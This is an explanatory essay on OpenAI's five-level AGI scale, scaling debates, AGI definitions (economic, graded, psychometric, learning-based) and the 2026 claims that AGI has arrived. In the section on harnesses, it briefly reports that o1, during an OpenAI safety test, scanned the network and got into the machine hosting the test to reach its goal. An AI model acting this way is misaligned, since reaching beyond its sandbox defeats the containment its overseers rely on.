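# Scaling to AGI, and whether an AI that runs a company is a separate milestone

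## OpenAI's five levels and the two questions they raise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with broad ability at about human level or above, though researchers and companies disagree about where the line falls. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to describe its progress towards AGI on a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. The scale raises two questions that people often conflate. One is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up their current methods. The other is whether an AI that runs a company would be a separate milestone or just the combined result of capable AI systems.

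### The scale and its history

OpenAI presented the levels to its employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024. Two days later, after a spokesperson had described them to the press, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made them public. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the list. They considered it a work in progress and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defined each level in one line, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeated these definitions.

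| Level | Name | Definition in the OpenAI document | Further detail from Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Matches a person with a doctorate and no tools on basic problems |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can act for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
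| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

Level four is loosely worded too. It is described both as aiding in invention and as coming up with the invention, which is much harder. A program that finds an engineer the right paper "aids in invention". OpenAI's levels are also easy to confuse with a different five-level scale that Google DeepMind researchers had published in November 2023. DeepMind's fifth level, "superhuman", is defined by how well the AI performs, whereas OpenAI's is defined by the kind of work it does.

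OpenAI told its staff that it was at level one and close to reaching level two. At the same meeting, its leaders demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4, its main model at the time. They thought the project showed something like human reasoning. Bloomberg reported the demonstration, citing an unnamed person, and the spokesperson said only that OpenAI always tests new capabilities.

OpenAI's list does not mention AGI, so it does not settle which level would qualify. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level five, at level four, or at some unlisted level six. The answer mattered financially because OpenAI's licences to Microsoft at the time covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. The Decoder judged that level five corresponds to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter,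 which is based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that o1 was taking OpenAI to the beginning of level two, and that level two "enables level three relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). In a November interview for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), he said OpenAI thought it had reached level two with o1. He also said he used to expect that the step from agents to innovators would need "some medium-sized or larger new ideas", but a handful of demonstrations had changed his mind. In one, a hackathon team used o1 to improve an airfoil over repeated rounds, from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. This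 is fairly thin evidence about scientific discovery, since the team brought its own design software and an airfoil has a clear measure of success.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent that uses its own web browser to look at pages, type, click and scroll. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) recorded that OpenAI called Operator its first "agent", and that Altman defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". A ten-minute errand satisfies that definition, but level three, in Bloomberg's account, requires several days of work.

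Since then OpenAI's leaders have also measured progress in other terms. *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman named two targets, an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether that was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). On December 1, 2026 Altman said that the company's next class of models would help people "discover new science", according to *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (ETV Bharat, 2026). That sounds a lot like level four, but it is a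 forecast about models OpenAI has yet to release. Neither Altman nor Brockman assigned a system to a numbered level in these remarks.

In a January 2025 interview summarized in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman gave one reason for caution about labels. "You can find people that would call each of those AGI", he said of the five levels. He hoped the levels would give a more specific sense of progress than a yes-or-no verdict on AGI.

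### What level five leaves open

That hope is hard to sustain for the top of the scale. Altman called level five "slightly amorphous" when he explained it to Y Combinator, and described it as roughly what an innovator does, at the scale of a whole company. OpenAI did not say how large the organization must be, and the word covers both a web shop with one owner and a carmaker. It also did not say how long the AI must run the organization, although a shop that survives a quiet week has shown much less than one that survives a lost supplier, a lawsuit and a recession. Nor did it say how much help people may give. Someone may have to sign the lease, approve large payments or step in when the software gets stuck, and if enough of this help is allowed, quite modest systems would qualify.

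Altman's October 2025 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen shows how widely the readings can differ. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman says it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, meaning one that runs the whole company. Cowen asks about a single division that is 85 percent run by AIs, and Altman says that is a small single-digit number of years away. They also discuss billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs, and a version of OpenAI in which Altman keeps the public role while an AI makes the decisions.

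An AI chief executive makes a company's decisions, though people may still do most of the work. A billion-dollar firm with three employees is a different achievement, because AI systems do most of the work while people make the decisions. The phrase "do the work of an organization" fits the three-person firm better, yet most people who hear of an AI that runs a company will picture the chief executive. A claim that someone has reached level five therefore needs to include the organization's size, the period covered and how much people still did.

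### How developers make and use a current system

Existing methods, which may or may not get that far, have two main parts. Altman told Y Combinator that a flip chart from one of OpenAI's earliest meetings already listed both: train a big model on unlabelled data, then "solve RL" (reinforcement learning).

The first part is now called pretraining. Developers start with a neural network that has billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network is nearly always a transformer, a design in which the processing of each word can draw on the other words around it. Developers feed it an enormous body of text, and at every point it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns a great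 deal of grammar, facts and patterns, because all of these help with prediction.

Developers can measure how well it predicts. If the network gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually occurred, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

A network that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it picked at random from twenty tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ in a post of November 30, 2026, and proposed using it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for safety thresholds.

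A network that continues text plausibly does not yet solve problems reliably, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores them. For sums and code, the grader can be a program that checks the answer or runs tests. For tasks without such a check, it can be a second model trained on human judgements. The algorithm then makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable. This method works best where grading is quick and reliable, whereas much of a company's work is graded months later, if at all.

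Developers can also have a model use more computation when it answers a question. Each token the model writes requires another pass through the network, so writing out long working before the answer takes more computation than answering at once. Axios reported that o1 could try several approaches to a question before it replied, while GPT-4o began its answer immediately.

Finally, tools and a harness, the software around the model, turn a model that answers questions into an agent. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction to use one, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, o1 had to break into a piece of software that turned out not to be running. It scanned the network, found access to the machine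 hosting the test, and got what it needed from there.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, shows how much the harness matters. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 percent on a setup that let the same model keep that reasoning. Statements about what a model can do are therefore about the model in a particular harness. Perplexity depends on the model alone, so it would not reflect the difference.

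### Two senses of scaling

In the narrow sense, scaling means making the pretrained model larger and training it on more data. In the broad sense, it means using more computation in any part of the process just described, including reinforcement learning and running the trained model. Many apparent disagreements about scaling arise because one side uses the narrow sense and the other uses the broad one.

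Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, doubts that narrow scaling is enough to reach AGI but believes that broad scaling is. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that AGI rests on transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning, all of which already exist. He also thinks that pretraining by itself is running into diminishing returns.

The debate of July 2024 had the same ambiguity. The sceptics Axios described expected language models to stall before reaching human-level reasoning, because ever-bigger models would need more money, energy and data than developers could supply. That is an argument against narrow scaling. The gains of o1, which came out later, came largely from reinforcement learning and from letting the model work longer when it is used. o1 did not refute the point about ever-bigger models, but it showed that developers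 had another way to make progress.

The broad sense has its own weakness, because it can expand to include new ideas. McGrew counts reasoning among the breakthroughs, and one of the speakers in the Y Combinator interview calls o1 "an architecture shift". If each new idea joins "current methods" as soon as it works, the claim that current methods suffice can never turn out false. To have any content, the claim needs a fixed list: large neural networks, mostly transformers, with pretraining, reinforcement learning, tools and extra computation at the time of use, as developers had them in late 2026. A separate breakthrough is then a new idea about architecture or learning that more computation and ordinary engineering would not supply. A better way for a harness to store notes is engineering. A network that keeps learning from each day's work, without a new training run and without losing what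 it knew, would probably count as a breakthrough. Some cases in between will be disputed.

### Why neither answer settles the other

The question about scaling concerns the route to AGI, while the question about level five is how AGI relates to an AI that can run a company, whatever route leads there. The two achievements might differ in definition, in date of arrival or in what it takes to reach them. A person can consistently hold any of the four combinations of answers to these questions.

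**Scaling is enough, and level five is not a separate milestone.** On this view, more computation produces agents that can do any office job, and a company is made up of such jobs. Garry Tan, who interviewed Altman for Y Combinator, leaned this way when he said that several agents working together and correcting one another already sounded to him like a very small organization.

**Scaling suffices, but level five is separate.** Altman's remarks come close to this position. He told Tan that OpenAI basically knew what to do to build AGI. A year later he told Cowen that an AI might be good at most of a company's decisions "pretty soon", but that society and the people inside the company might take much longer to get comfortable with it. In this account, level five comes later because people take time to trust the AI.

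**Scaling is not enough, and level five is not a separate milestone.** Someone might think that AGI must be able to learn on the job and retain what it learns, and that no amount of computation will give current methods this ability. They might also think that a system with this ability could do every job in a company, including chief executive. On this view, AGI and the AI-run company depend on the same new idea and would arrive together.

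**Scaling does not suffice, and level five is separate.** Someone may think AGI needs a new idea and still expect an AI-run company to come first. Running a small web shop that resells phone cases takes a few routine skills and no inventions. OpenAI's wording does not rule out counting such a shop as an organization. If it counts, current agents might reach level five without being general, and perhaps without passing through level four.

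The failure of an AI-run business can still be evidence on both questions, depending on why it fails. If the agent keeps repeating a mistake that a human manager would have learned from in a week, that suggests current methods lack something needed for both AGI and an AI-run company. If the business fails because no bank will open an account for it, that is a reason to expect AI-run companies later than AGI, but it isn't evidence about whether scaling works.

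## Definitions of AGI in use

Both questions depend on what AGI means, and people define it quite differently. Some definitions compare AI with people doing paid work. Others replace a single threshold with a series of levels, or adapt the tests psychologists use to measure human abilities. Still others put less weight on what a system can already do than on how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

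### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019.

The words "highly autonomous" exclude a system that needs someone to direct each step. To "outperform" human workers, a system must do more than match them. The charter makes no exception for physical work, so nursing, plumbing and driving all count as economically valuable. A system confined to a computer could therefore fall short even if it did every office job.

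It is less clear whether to count "most" by jobs or by wages, and the charter gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose that in an economy of 100 workers, sixty earn $20,000 a year and forty earn $80,000. An AI that outperforms only the forty better-paid workers covers a minority of the jobs but 73 percent of the wages ($3.2 million out of $4.4 million). An AI that outperforms only the other sixty covers most of the jobs but 27 percent of the wages.

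Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a threshold that weights jobs by money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his test as an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes for a given job if it does the work and the employer ends up hiring it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs by this weighting, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. In the example above, the AI that replaces the forty well-paid workers would meet his threshold and the other AI would not.

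The charter also doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. Fletcher and Khan point out that definitions of this kind could refer to the best person at a task, a random person, or an average over everybody. These standards differ enormously for skilled work. Most adults have never drafted a contract for a house sale, so a system could be better than a random adult at drafting one and still be useless to a law firm.

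People who restate OpenAI's definition often change it without saying so. Fortune (2025) gave it as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a person or better. That version drops autonomy and physical work, and it counts matching people as enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses "most economically valuable work at or above human level". The report describes this as similar to the charter's definition, but deliberately emphasizes measurable task performance rather than the independent pursuit of goals. Google DeepMind's short definition, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", also leaves out economic value. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has said that AGI is often seen as the point where AI matches people at *all* tasks, a standard that an AI would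 miss by falling short on a single task.

Economic definitions of AGI have an advantage over exams because people mostly pay for work that is useful to them, so a system has less room to do well at something that doesn't matter. But the work that counts as valuable changes over time. When software makes a kind of work almost free, as it did with adding up columns of figures by hand, that work loses most of its economic value and no longer counts. An AI could outperform people at most of the work that was valuable in 2018, while people might be earning their living from whatever it still does badly. Whether that AI is AGI depends on which year's economy the definition refers to, and OpenAI's charter does not specify one.

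### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI also put this vague definition into a contract, its 2019 agreement with Microsoft, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's rights covered only pre-AGI technology, so their scope depended on this definition, and Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

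The companies later agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure, based on profit. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, which were about $100 billion according to the documents. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft had aimed for a $92 billion return in planning documents from early 2023, a figure that came out in court in May 2026. That target would be consistent with a cap of roughly $100 billion for all the early investors together, though it was an investment goal and not a definition of AGI.

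A profit threshold does not measure intelligence. An advertising system that does one thing extremely well could earn $100 billion, while a system as capable as any person could earn very little if five competitors sold the same thing at cost. The words "ability to generate" also make the threshold less precise than it looks, because somebody has to judge what a system could earn before it has earned it. Fletcher and Khan also ask how anyone would attribute the profit to the AI itself. The threshold looked remote at the time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

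In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. The verdict would have had several consequences:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud, lasted until AGI.
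- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer ended with AGI. They ran through 2032 and covered post-AGI models too.

Microsoft did not publish a criterion for the panel to apply. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. The panel would presumably have used that definition. If it was still the profit threshold, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting at least as much as in computer science.

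Two months later the question lost most of its commercial importance. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause had been removed. The announcement is a summary that does not mention AGI, so the full contract may still contain a definition, but none of the published terms depends on one.

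The history shows why definitions written by interested parties deserve caution. While the AGI clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, regardless of what the technology could do. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold may have given both sides an incentive to delay and to keep definitions vague.

### Graded definitions

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes rating a system's performance and generality separately instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance has five levels above "no AI", all defined by comparison with people. A narrow system is rated on one task or a small set of tasks, while a general system must reach a level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill.

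| Level | Performance required | Narrow example from 2023 | General example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
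| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The comparison is with *skilled* adults, whereas the charter leaves the comparison group unspecified. For writing in English, the group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent AGI", at level two, comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

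To qualify for a level of AGI, a system has to reach that level on most tasks, but not necessarily all. Suppose a system takes a test of 100 tasks and scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 45 of them, the 60th on 15 and the 10th on the other 40. It reaches the 50th percentile on 60 tasks, so it qualifies as Competent AGI, even though it does worse than 90% of skilled adults on the rest. It reaches the 90th percentile on only 45, so it is not Expert AGI, although a user who tried it only on those tasks would think it was.

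Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people use a system. At the lowest level, AI is a tool and a person controls the whole task. The AI takes more of the initiative at each of the next three levels, which are consultant, collaborator and expert. At the highest level, it is an agent that works on its own. More capable systems make higher autonomy possible, but whoever deploys the system chooses how much to allow. A hospital could use an Expert AGI purely as a consultant, and it would still be an Expert AGI. Under the charter's definition, the same system might not count as AGI, because it would lack autonomy.

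In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel described AI agents along four separate dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change in its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. Generality has five grades, from an agent built for a single task to one that can take on the full range of tasks that people do. Separating the dimensions is useful for describing a system like a driverless taxi, which acts for hours without supervision and has real effects on the world but would rank near the bottom for generality. The scheme is a way to describe agents, not a test of whether one is AGI.

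All of these grades depend on a list of tasks. Fletcher and Khan object that *Levels of AGI* leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them, and in the example above that choice determines the grade. If the testers drop twenty of the tasks that the system does badly, it is at or above the 90th percentile on 45 out of 80 and becomes an Expert AGI without any change to the software. The levels also leave out the work of an organization, as Fortune (2024) noted when OpenAI's scale appeared. A superhuman system at the top of DeepMind's scale outperforms every individual person, but the scale does not measure whether it could do what ten thousand people do together.

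### A psychometric definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and lists the abilities this involves. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the idea that scaling leads to AGI. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Psychologists take each group to reflect one broad ability.

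Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten such abilities for AI and gave each one a weight of 10 percent. A system's AGI score is the sum over the ten domains:

S = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀, with each d between 0 and 10.

A score of 100 percent means AGI. These are the results for the two models they scored:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
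| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit does not solve | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
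| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), theory of mind (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know or believe. The adaptation task is to sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation, which adds up to 7 out of 10. GPT-4 scored zero on all five.

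The total rose by 30 points between the two models, and 12 of those points came from sight and sound (6 for auditory processing, 4 for visual processing, and 2 for working memory involving images or several senses). The version of GPT-4 scored could not take in or produce images or sound. The other 18 points came from reasoning (7), mathematics (6), reading and writing (4) and knowledge (1). So about two-fifths of the measured progress towards AGI came from adding sight and sound to a text model, which broadens its abilities but is different from improving its thinking.

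Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers everyday tasks such as recalling what was discussed with a colleague yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the team agreed on earlier in the week. Each of the ten domains counts for 10 percent of the total, so a system that scores zero in any one of them can reach at most 90 percent. Perfecting every other ability in GPT-5 would raise its score from 57 to 90 percent.

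Adding up the domain scores is too generous because strength in one domain can make up for an absence in another. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90 percent, which sounds nearly complete, but a person who could form no new memories would be unable to hold down most jobs. If the scorers took the geometric mean of the ten domain scores instead, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score zero overall because each has a zero in at least one domain. That seems too harsh for systems that millions of people find useful. The equal weights are also a choice, made to reward breadth. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51. The profile across the ten domains is therefore more informative than the total.

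The ten abilities on the list come from a theory about people, which used factor analysis to group abilities by how they vary together in humans. A person with perfect marks in mathematics can nearly always remember this morning's conversation, so a tester rarely needs to check. An AI can have one ability without the other, as GPT-5 does. That is a good reason to test each ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but it also weakens the case that ten abilities derived from people are the right ten for machines. An AI could get full marks on all of them and still lack something that every human test-taker has and that psychologists never thought to measure.

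Testers also have some discretion. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a specification rather than an automatic test, so anyone can assess by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best evaluations available. They want to measure underlying abilities, and are wary of tasks that a system can solve by compensating for an ability it lacks. An agent whose harness writes notes to a file and reads them back the next day could probably answer a question about the previous day's conversation. One tester might accept this as memory storage, comparing it to a person's use of a diary, while another might say it compensates for a missing ability. Their scores for the same agent would then differ by up to ten points.

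GPT-5, which scored 57 percent, came out in August 2025. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so that total doesn't indicate how systems in late 2026 would score.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their score excludes specialized professional knowledge and physical skills, and they do not present it as a direct predictor of automation. An AI could score 100 percent and still, like a well-educated adult without surgical training, be unable to perform surgery.

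### Learning-based definitions

An adult who cannot practice medicine could still go to medical school and learn how. Some researchers think general intelligence is this ability to learn new skills, which a list of what a system can already do leaves out.

The most general account is also the oldest one here. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is one of the authors behind *Levels of AGI*, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They call their measure universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

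Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

- **π** is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess against a fixed opponent is an environment, and so is a maze with food in it.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed one.
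- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It measures success.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

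A toy example with three environments shows how the sum rewards breadth. Their complexities are 3, 4 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.125. An all-rounder that earns 0.6 in each environment scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32), or about 0.131. The all-rounder's score is only slightly higher because simple environments carry most of the weight.

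The formula has no term for learning, but the agent starts each environment without being told which one it is in, so an agent that cannot work out the rules from what happens will collect little reward in most of E. The formula also doesn't refer to people. This avoids having to choose which humans to compare an agent with, but it also means that there is no value of Υ at which an agent becomes AGI.

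Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Because the weights fall so steeply, changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. The formula also leaves out computation time, so an agent that computes for a billion years before choosing a move scores the same as one that answers in a second, provided the moves are equally good. Pei Wang's 2019 definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, instead makes scarcity essential to intelligence, which it describes as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Fletcher and Khan regard the Legg–Hutter definition as powerful for building theory, but note that it leaves out resource limits and the social conditions in which a real system has to work.

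François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, started from a different complaint. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough data or enough hand-built knowledge. High skill then reveals how much someone spent, and little about the system's capacity to handle anything else. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, over a stated range of tasks. In simplified form:

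intelligence = average over tasks of [ w · D / (P + X) ].

Here w is the value the tester puts on a task, and D is the task's generalization difficulty, meaning how much of the solution remains unknown to someone who has found the simplest way to handle the practice problems. P (priors) is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and X (experience) is the relevant information it received while learning. The full version also averages over the different courses of training the system might have had.

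For example, two systems might learn to do a task with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6 equally well. The first began with little relevant knowledge (P = 0.1) and needed few examples (X = 0.2), so its result is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second began with more knowledge (P = 0.3) and practised heavily (X = 0.9), so its result is 0.6/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the first is four times as intelligent as the second, although both would get the same mark on a conventional test.

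This looks damaging for current models, which are trained on trillions of tokens. Treating pretraining as more like human evolution than an individual's schooling would not help much, because Chollet's formula would then count relevant knowledge under priors (P) instead of experience (X), and both are in the denominator. A better defence is that only information relevant to the task counts. If a task is new enough, most of the training data is irrelevant, and a model that learns the task from three examples deserves a high score. Checking this for an actual model would require knowing what was in its training data, which developers mostly keep secret. Like the Legg–Hutter formula, Chollet's also relies on a kind of complexity that nobody can compute exactly. His practical answer was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed so that memorized knowledge is of little use.

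Chollet's measure assesses skill acquisition, which is different from continual learning. A system might learn a new game in ten minutes, play it well, and retain none of it once the session ends. It would do well on Chollet's measure but score zero for long-term memory storage in the psychometric test. An employee needs to both acquire skills and retain them, and so would an AI that ran a company.

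### What each definition requires

Because of these differences, a system can be AGI under one definition but not another. Suppose an AI outperforms people at most paid work, but only because its developer retrains it every month on records of that work, and it remembers nothing between trainings. It could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but would score at most 90 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. An AI with only the abilities of a well-educated adult would score 100 percent under that definition, but would do worse than trained accountants, electricians and surgeons at their jobs.

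None of these definitions requires an AI to run an organization. The charter comes closest, since management is economically valuable work, but an AI could outperform people at most economically valuable work and still be a poor manager. In the table, "AGI" for *Levels of AGI* means the Competent level. The two learning-based rows show what it takes to score well, because neither measure has a threshold for AGI.

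| Definition | Autonomy | Physical work | Learning on the job | Superiority to experts | Running an organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Yes | Not excluded | Not mentioned | Unclear: must outperform "humans" | No |
| Reported profit threshold (2023) | No | No | No | No | No: only the ability to earn about $100 billion |
| Sarma and colleagues (2026) | No | Not excluded | Not mentioned | No: human level is enough | No |
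| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | No: separate scale | No | Yes: learning new skills is among the tasks | No: median skilled adult | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | No | No | Yes: memory storage is a tenth of the score | No: well-educated adult | No |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Yes: the agent picks every action | No | Yes, in effect | No human comparison | No |
| Chollet (2019) | No | No | Partly: fast learning, but not lasting memory | No | No |

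## Whether today's systems already qualify

In 2026 several prominent people said that AGI had already arrived. Some gave arguments, while others only asserted it. Some critics replied that the systems fell short, and others that there was no agreed threshold for AGI.

### The claims of 2026

Early in the year, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay called *2026: This is AGI*. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and breaks this ability into three parts: knowledge from pretraining, reasoning from extra computation before the model answers, and the ability to keep trying until something works, which it attributes to long-running agents. In one example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to lead the company's relations with software developers. A search by job title doesn't help, so the agent looks through conference talks instead, and after about half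 an hour it has a candidate and a draft email.

The essay describes well how agents differ from the chatbots of 2023, but its definition is very loose because it does not specify how often an agent has to figure things out or which people it has to match. Sequoia invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and was encouraging founders to build businesses on these agents.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious that spring. He said the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He expected AGI to remain "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but to be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. When a Sequoia partner asked him on April 30 about Sequoia's claim, he answered "about 80%" (transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026).

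By September 3, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman had changed his mind. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite before the launch, when he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

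Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre. He had made a similar claim in March, using a modest definition of his own. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra. Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but Huang gave no definition this time, so there was nothing specific to check.

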